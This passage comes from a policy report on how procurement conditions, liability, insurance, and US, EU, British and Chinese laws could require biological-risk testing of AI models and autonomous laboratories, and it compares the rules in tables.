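|---|---|---|
| Language model | Before the agency signs, and again after each major update, an independent evaluator tests the developer's most capable public model, with and without its safeguards, and sends the agency the full results | The evaluator, which also confirms that the tested model is the one on sale |
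| Biological model | The university runs a set of harmless proxy tests, including after retraining, and waits for the agency's reply before it publishes the weights | A reviewer who repeats a sample of the tests |
| Autonomous laboratory | The laboratory verifies every customer, screens every experiment, and accepts disguised test requests at any time | Auditors who pose as ordinary customers |

The condition for the language model has no pass mark, so the agency would read the results and decide whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. It could insist on changes or refuse to sign.

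Timing matters most for the biological model because the agency can't recall the weights once the university has published them, even if it takes back its money. The grant should therefore pay for the tests and give the agency a deadline, perhaps 30 days, after which the university may publish. Without a deadline, a slow official could hold up a harmless model for months.

The agency could base the paperwork on NIH's draft biosafety policy (2026), which requires an institution's authorised representative to submit a written assurance that the institution will comply. NIH must approve the assurance, which lasts four years. That period may suit a university's general procedures, but it is too long for the test of a particular model, since most of the leading biological tools in the Global Risk Index were less than 18 months old.

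For the laboratory, the words "every customer" matter most, because a laboratory that screened only the agency's experiments would be checking one of the customers least likely to raise suspicion. The agency might have to pay more for this condition, or no laboratory might accept it. Because there are only a handful of providers, one public customer may not have enough bargaining power, so several agencies would do better to set the same terms together.

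### Who escapes?

The maker of a free open model has no contract to lose. Under SecureBio's phrase "buys or deploys", an agency would have to get such a model tested before its staff used it, but by then anyone could already have downloaded the weights. If the model did badly in testing, the agency could only decline to use it.

A company with no public customers or grants also escapes, because $V$ is zero. The rules would only partly cover some biological models, such as Evo 2, which came from the nonprofit Arc Institute, Stanford University and the chip company Nvidia. A condition on all research at institutions with federal grants could reach Stanford's scientists whoever paid for the project, but a partner that took no federal money would be exempt and could publish the weights.

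US purchasing and funding rules bind foreign suppliers only if they want American business. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US requirements for market access could spread DNA screening abroad without a treaty, and recommends aligning them with ISO standards. A foreign DNA company may find it simpler to screen all its orders the same way than to screen only the American ones. The argument is weaker for AI, because a foreign developer can give its model away without seeking anything from an American agency.

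The U.S. Code's *Ensuring intelligence community procurement of domestic United States production of synthetic DNA* requires a policy to stop intelligence agencies from contracting with certain Chinese suppliers for products made with synthetic DNA or RNA. This may protect the agencies from suppliers they distrust, but it gives those suppliers no reason to screen their other customers.

Purchasing rules can't be the main defence against a determined attacker, who can choose a model from any of these groups. But they could bring independent testing to the most capable commercial models sooner than a new law would. They would also give evaluators steady work and show which test methods are effective in practice.

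### Safe harbours, tax credits and insurance

Some incentives could reach companies that don't sell to the government. SecureBio suggests a safe harbour, which would protect a developer from some lawsuits if it submitted its models for testing and dealt with the risks found. Developers have reason to want this protection because they could already face legal claims if their models contribute to harm. It would also remove a reason to avoid testing, which is that finding a danger creates evidence that could be used against the developer in court.

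A safe harbour based on a weak test would protect developers from legal claims by people their models harmed. Developers would also have little reason to do more than the test required. A narrower safe harbour would reduce both problems. It could cover only the risks the evaluator examined, and end if the developer hid a result or left a known problem unfixed.

A safe harbour may also do little to reduce the worst risks. If a company worth $50 billion contributed to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, the victims could recover at most 5% of their losses from it. The company therefore fears lawsuits too little in relation to the harm, and protection from them is worth too little to it. Safe harbours probably have more influence over smaller incidents, which a company could pay for and survive.

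Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose safe harbours too, along with tax credits and priority access to federal testbeds, for organisations that adopt measures such as independent audits. A tax credit would lower the cost of testing, but much of the money might go to large developers for tests they already run. It would also reward spending on tests regardless of their quality. Universities generally pay no income tax, so the credit would not help the academic groups that build many biological models. Grants for testing or free access to a testbed would help them more.

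Insurers could impose a standard without government money. An insurer might ask for an independent evaluation before covering a developer, and charge more if the results were bad. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no record of losses from AI-assisted pandemics. A single pandemic could also produce claims from many customers at once, so insurers would probably exclude pandemics or cap what they pay.

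Accidents in autonomous laboratories are easier to insure. Spills, contaminated samples and equipment failures happen often enough for insurers to learn which precautions work, especially if laboratories report near misses to a registry like the one GovAI proposes. Insurers could then offer lower premiums to laboratories that can pause their robots safely, including those without federal funding.

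## Which laws already require biological evaluations?

Purchasing and funding rules do not apply to companies that want no public money. Laws can cover those companies, but no American law yet requires an AI developer to run a particular biological test. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to follow what they publish. New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. The European Union goes further by requiring the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. All these laws are about language models, and they do not cover nearly all biological models or any autonomous laboratories.

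### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

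A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. By the day of release, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A smaller company that trained an equally powerful model would have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. It would not have to mention biology, but it could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

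SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer, so models already released don't raise the baseline for judging new ones. The legislature didn't define "expert-level", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that turns a beginner into a merely competent technician.

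SB 53 requires testing only indirectly, by making developers keep the promises in their own frameworks. Suppose Developer A promises to run a yoghurt trial before every major release. If it skips the trial, the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Developer B promises only that its experts will consider the available evidence, so it can release its model without a trial and still comply. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Developer A could also change its framework. It would have 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could apparently drop the trial and release the model before publishing either.

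The penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer that expected a month's delay to cost $40 million, as in the earlier example, would save money by skipping the test and paying the fine. Whistleblower protections may be a stronger deterrent. An employee who assesses these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the law bars the developer from retaliating.

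Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A biological incident counts only once harm has occurred. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic disclosed that some users, who were working scientists, had got around its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. California's rule probably wouldn't require a report of such a case, although reports of near misses like this would help other developers.

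New York's RAISE Act uses much of the same wording. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, as introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs.

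The new office can also write rules, and may consider additional requirements for reporting and publication. This could be the most useful power in any of the state laws. Without new legislation, the office could require every large developer to report its biological tests in a common format, such as STREAM's, though the law doesn't oblige it to do so.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It was the first to require an independent audit every year. The requirements for audits and published frameworks start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must give the auditor the materials needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to the law firm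 Wilson Sonsini. However, the audit checks whether companies have complied with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could confirm that Developer B's experts had considered the evidence, but couldn't make B run a trial.

California's and New York's laws don't cover biological models. Training Evo 2 took about one forty-fifth of the computing needed to meet the laws' threshold. Even a much larger successor would not be covered, because both laws apply only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The laws do cover an agent that operates a biological model, if the agent materially contributes to the harm. In that case, the duties fall on the agent's developer, not on the biological model's makers.

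### Federal promises

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The review covers only cyber risk, so a model could pass through it without anyone testing it for biological risk. CAISI's separate agreements with developers can cover biology, but they are voluntary too. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how the review works. In September, a coalition asked the president to release the review's confidential framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

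On September 29, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

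- by December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls;
- by January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these commitments mentions biology. A company could keep all of them by hiring an auditor with no biologists on its staff. As Stan notes, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The minimum standards are also internal, so the six companies could each adopt different ones. Still, the accord may have some legal effect through California's SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer might violate that ban if it falsely announced that an auditor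 had checked its biological safeguards.

### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill uses the same computing threshold as the states. It would require a published framework and a yearly outside audit from developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

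The bill would correct the main weakness of the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so Developer B could no longer comply by promising almost nothing. The penalty would also be larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, closer to what a developer might save by skipping a test.

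For developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary would also assess whether safeguards were adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on the licences, which could help exclude verifiers with no knowledge of biology.

The bill's definition of adequate is hard to apply to biorisk. A model's expected benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year, and that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if its yearly chance of causing a pandemic is below

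$$\frac{\$50\ \text{billion}}{\$10\ \text{trillion}} = 0.5\%.$$

It would pass easily at 0.1% and fail badly at 1%, but no existing test can distinguish between those two figures. The rule would also let a more profitable model pose a greater danger. A verifier could more easily apply a threshold for uplift with a stated method and comparison group.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. That protects small companies, but the government couldn't regulate a dangerous biological model that falls below them without a new Act of Congress. The bill deals sensibly with open weights. Releasing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification, and the developer would then have to publish a new report.

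Other bills deal with biology more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against its unintended use for biological threats. Another Senate bill, S. 4363, would add engineering biology to the next biodefence threat assessment. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would extend screening to privately funded purchases, as NTI has urged, but would not require developers to test AI models.

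### Who should set the rules, Congress or the states?

Much of the argument in Congress is about whether a federal law should override state laws. In June, two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. According to a document from one sponsor's office, the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call (2026) found nothing in the bill that distinguished this from overriding them. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards. The draft met immediate opposition.

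A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in exchange, the draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

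Supporters of a single federal law complain of a "fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters called it in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Levi and colleagues also see a patchwork emerging. Davis Wright Tremaine, however, considers the three state laws substantially harmonised and in effect already a national standard. The wording of the laws supports this view for now. California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost identical terms, and a developer can meet both states' deadlines for reporting incidents by always reporting within 72 hours.

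The complaint would become much stronger if states prescribed tests. If California required a comparison group with a search engine and New York required one with printed manuals, a developer would have to run its trial twice. A single federal method would then be better than several state ones. But Congress should time any override carefully, because the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write the rules and developers a year to publish their frameworks. If state laws lapsed immediately, developers would have no binding rule to follow for months.

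The main federal changes since the November elections have come from the White House, which published the DNA screening policy and announced the accord's deadlines. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, carry out adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. A general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue, and it does not exempt models with systemic risk that have open weights.

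The Act's article on these duties doesn't mention biology. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four risks that every signatory must assess for these models. This category covers both accidents and attacks. It includes the help a model gives to beginners and any increase in the harm that experts could cause. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and must report to the EU AI Office when they release a model.

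The Code also requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Evaluators should draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, including with tools, which gives providers a good reason to test their agents with biological models. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, whereas SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week.

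Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Meta refused to, but those that don't sign must still comply with the Act. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) reports that the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses the alternative methods of companies that haven't signed. The Code therefore has some influence over Meta too.

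The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to add safeguards or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, hundreds of times California's limit for a single violation.

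So far, the evidence this power depends on is difficult to use. GovAI found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Evaluations also focus on the standard public version of a model and cover other versions, such as those offered through trusted access, less consistently. The AI Office also has little information about how providers monitor and respond to biological risks before and after release.

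If Developers A and B both sent their yoghurt trials to Brussels, the Office would receive one result of 1.5 and another of 3 without a common basis for judging them. GovAI makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access;
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risk after release;
- report how well safeguards work and how robust they are against biological misuse;
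- match each capability threshold to a named response;
- report biological uplift in a standard format.

The first recommendation would affect products such as GPT-Rosalind. The fourth would stop a provider from deciding what a threshold means only after its model has crossed it. The last would show the Office why A and B disagreed. Providers could adopt much of what the recommendations propose now, but some depend on new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

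### Why biological models fall outside the Act

Many biological models are not general-purpose models under the Act, because they can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Commission's guidelines, two signs of a general-purpose model are training with more than $10^{23}$ operations and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. Evo 2 easily meets the first criterion but probably not the second, because it generates DNA. Its training compute is also well below the level at which the Commission presumes systemic risk.

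The exemption for scientific research that Pannu and colleagues noted is a separate obstacle. It covers models developed and put into service solely for research. Removing it would not by itself bring protein design models under the rules for general-purpose models, because a company that sells such a model already loses the exemption, but the model is still not general-purpose. The EU would need a separate category based on biological capability to cover these tools.

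The European Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would place its main biosecurity duties on suppliers of synthetic DNA and of the machines that make it. They would have to check for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers. Parliament and the member states have yet to adopt the Act. Hopkins discusses the European plans alongside similar initiatives in Britain and New Zealand.

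### Britain and China

Britain has no law that requires AI systems to be tested for biological risk. Its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation, and the government's October 2024 screening guidance for DNA suppliers is voluntary.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment before the launch of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The technical standard behind these assessments focuses on banned content, discrimination and similar problems, and doesn't include uplift trials. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards body and its partners published in September 2025, lists the spread of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk, but developers are not legally required to follow the framework.

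### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires on biology | When | Enforcement | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments | Since January 2026 | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Language models |
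| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, if the model operates in New York | As in California, in more detail | January 1, 2027 | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Language models |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework and have it audited every year | In force in January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The state, with outside auditors | Language models |
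| June 2026 federal order | Developers that volunteer | Nothing | In effect | None | None |
| White House accord | Six companies | Nothing specific; auditors and internal standards | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 | None | Mainly language models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers, with more duties for the very largest | Meet federal minimum requirements; audits and licensed verifiers | Not passed | US and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | Language models |
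| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (bill) | Suppliers of synthetic DNA | Screen orders and customers | Not passed | Commerce Department | None directly |
| EU AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model and reduce risks; the Code names biological risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Language models, including agents |
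| EU Biotech Act (proposal) | Mainly suppliers of synthetic DNA and synthesis machines | Screen orders and customers | Not adopted | Not settled | None directly |
| Britain | Developers that volunteer | Nothing by law | In effect | None | Mainly language models |
| China's generative AI rules | Certain public AI services | A security assessment, mainly of content | Since August 2023 | Chinese regulators | Language models |

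### When a law refers to a standard

Most of these laws leave the testing method for others to decide, so a technical standard could supply one and become binding in several ways.

Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. It applies once a recognised European standards body has written the standard and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Companies may use a different method, but they have to show that it is good enough. Most follow the standard because that is safer, so it becomes close to compulsory. No such standard exists yet for biological evaluations. Until one does, providers can use the Code to show that they comply, although it doesn't give them the same presumption.

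California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and then holds them to what they wrote. If a developer writes that it follows NIST's guidance on uplift studies, it must do so or face a penalty, even though NIST calls the guidance voluntary. A less careful developer can avoid this duty by describing its approach in vaguer terms.

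SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's incident-reporting rules. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates California law. The legislature could do the same for testing by letting developers choose between a state method and an approved federal one.

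A duty of care, such as the one in the Senate draft, would give standards force through the courts. If someone sued a developer after an attack, a judge or jury would have to decide whether the developer's testing had been reasonable, and a published standard would be strong evidence of what a reasonable developer does. The risk of a lawsuit would encourage testing without a regulator, but courts would judge that testing only after people had been hurt.

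When US federal regulations incorporate an outside standard, they refer to a particular edition, and the agency must amend its rules to adopt a new one. That would be a serious problem for biological benchmarks, which can saturate within a couple of years. A law could instead fix the parts of a test that change slowly, such as who takes part in a trial and what the comparison group may use, and let a public body replace the questions.

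### Are binding rules worth their cost?

The cost of testing is a weak objection to the present laws, because they apply mainly to very large companies. If an independent test costs $2 million, as in the earlier example, that is 0.4% of the revenue at which California's main duties begin, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. Delay costs them more, but a rule could limit it by letting evaluators start on an early version of the model and setting a deadline for their report. A law that also covered university groups would have to provide cheap proxy tests and public funding.

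A better objection is that laws can be too rigid. One that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this by leaving the methods open, but that has led to the lack of comparability that GovAI found. Their computing thresholds can also become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations may match one that exceeded that threshold two years earlier. California has planned for this by having a state department review the definitions every year.

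The best argument for the accord is that voluntary commitments are easier to revise than laws. The companies and the White House agreed on dates about two months after signing it, faster than most legislatures could act. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment just as quickly.

The third objection is that strict rules drive away companies and researchers. A company can't escape these laws just by moving its headquarters. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, and the EU's applies to models offered on its market, so to avoid either law a developer would have to give up its customers there. Some developers may release useful models later in Europe than elsewhere. But a leading developer seems unlikely to abandon either market to avoid a biological test that it already runs voluntarily.

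The objection is stronger for biological models, whose makers often have no customers to lose. A scientist who found one country's rules too slow could join a laboratory elsewhere and publish the same weights, which people in the first country could then download. The first country would lose a researcher without gaining any protection. Governments should therefore try to agree on a threshold with other countries where such models are made.

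Some critics think current laws require too little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", citing companies' own warnings that their models may enable biological threats. For the largest language models, this criticism is more convincing than the objections about cost. The developers of these models already run biological tests, so requiring them to use a common method and let an outsider check the results would add little expense. It would also remove the advantage that California's law now gives to a company that promises less.
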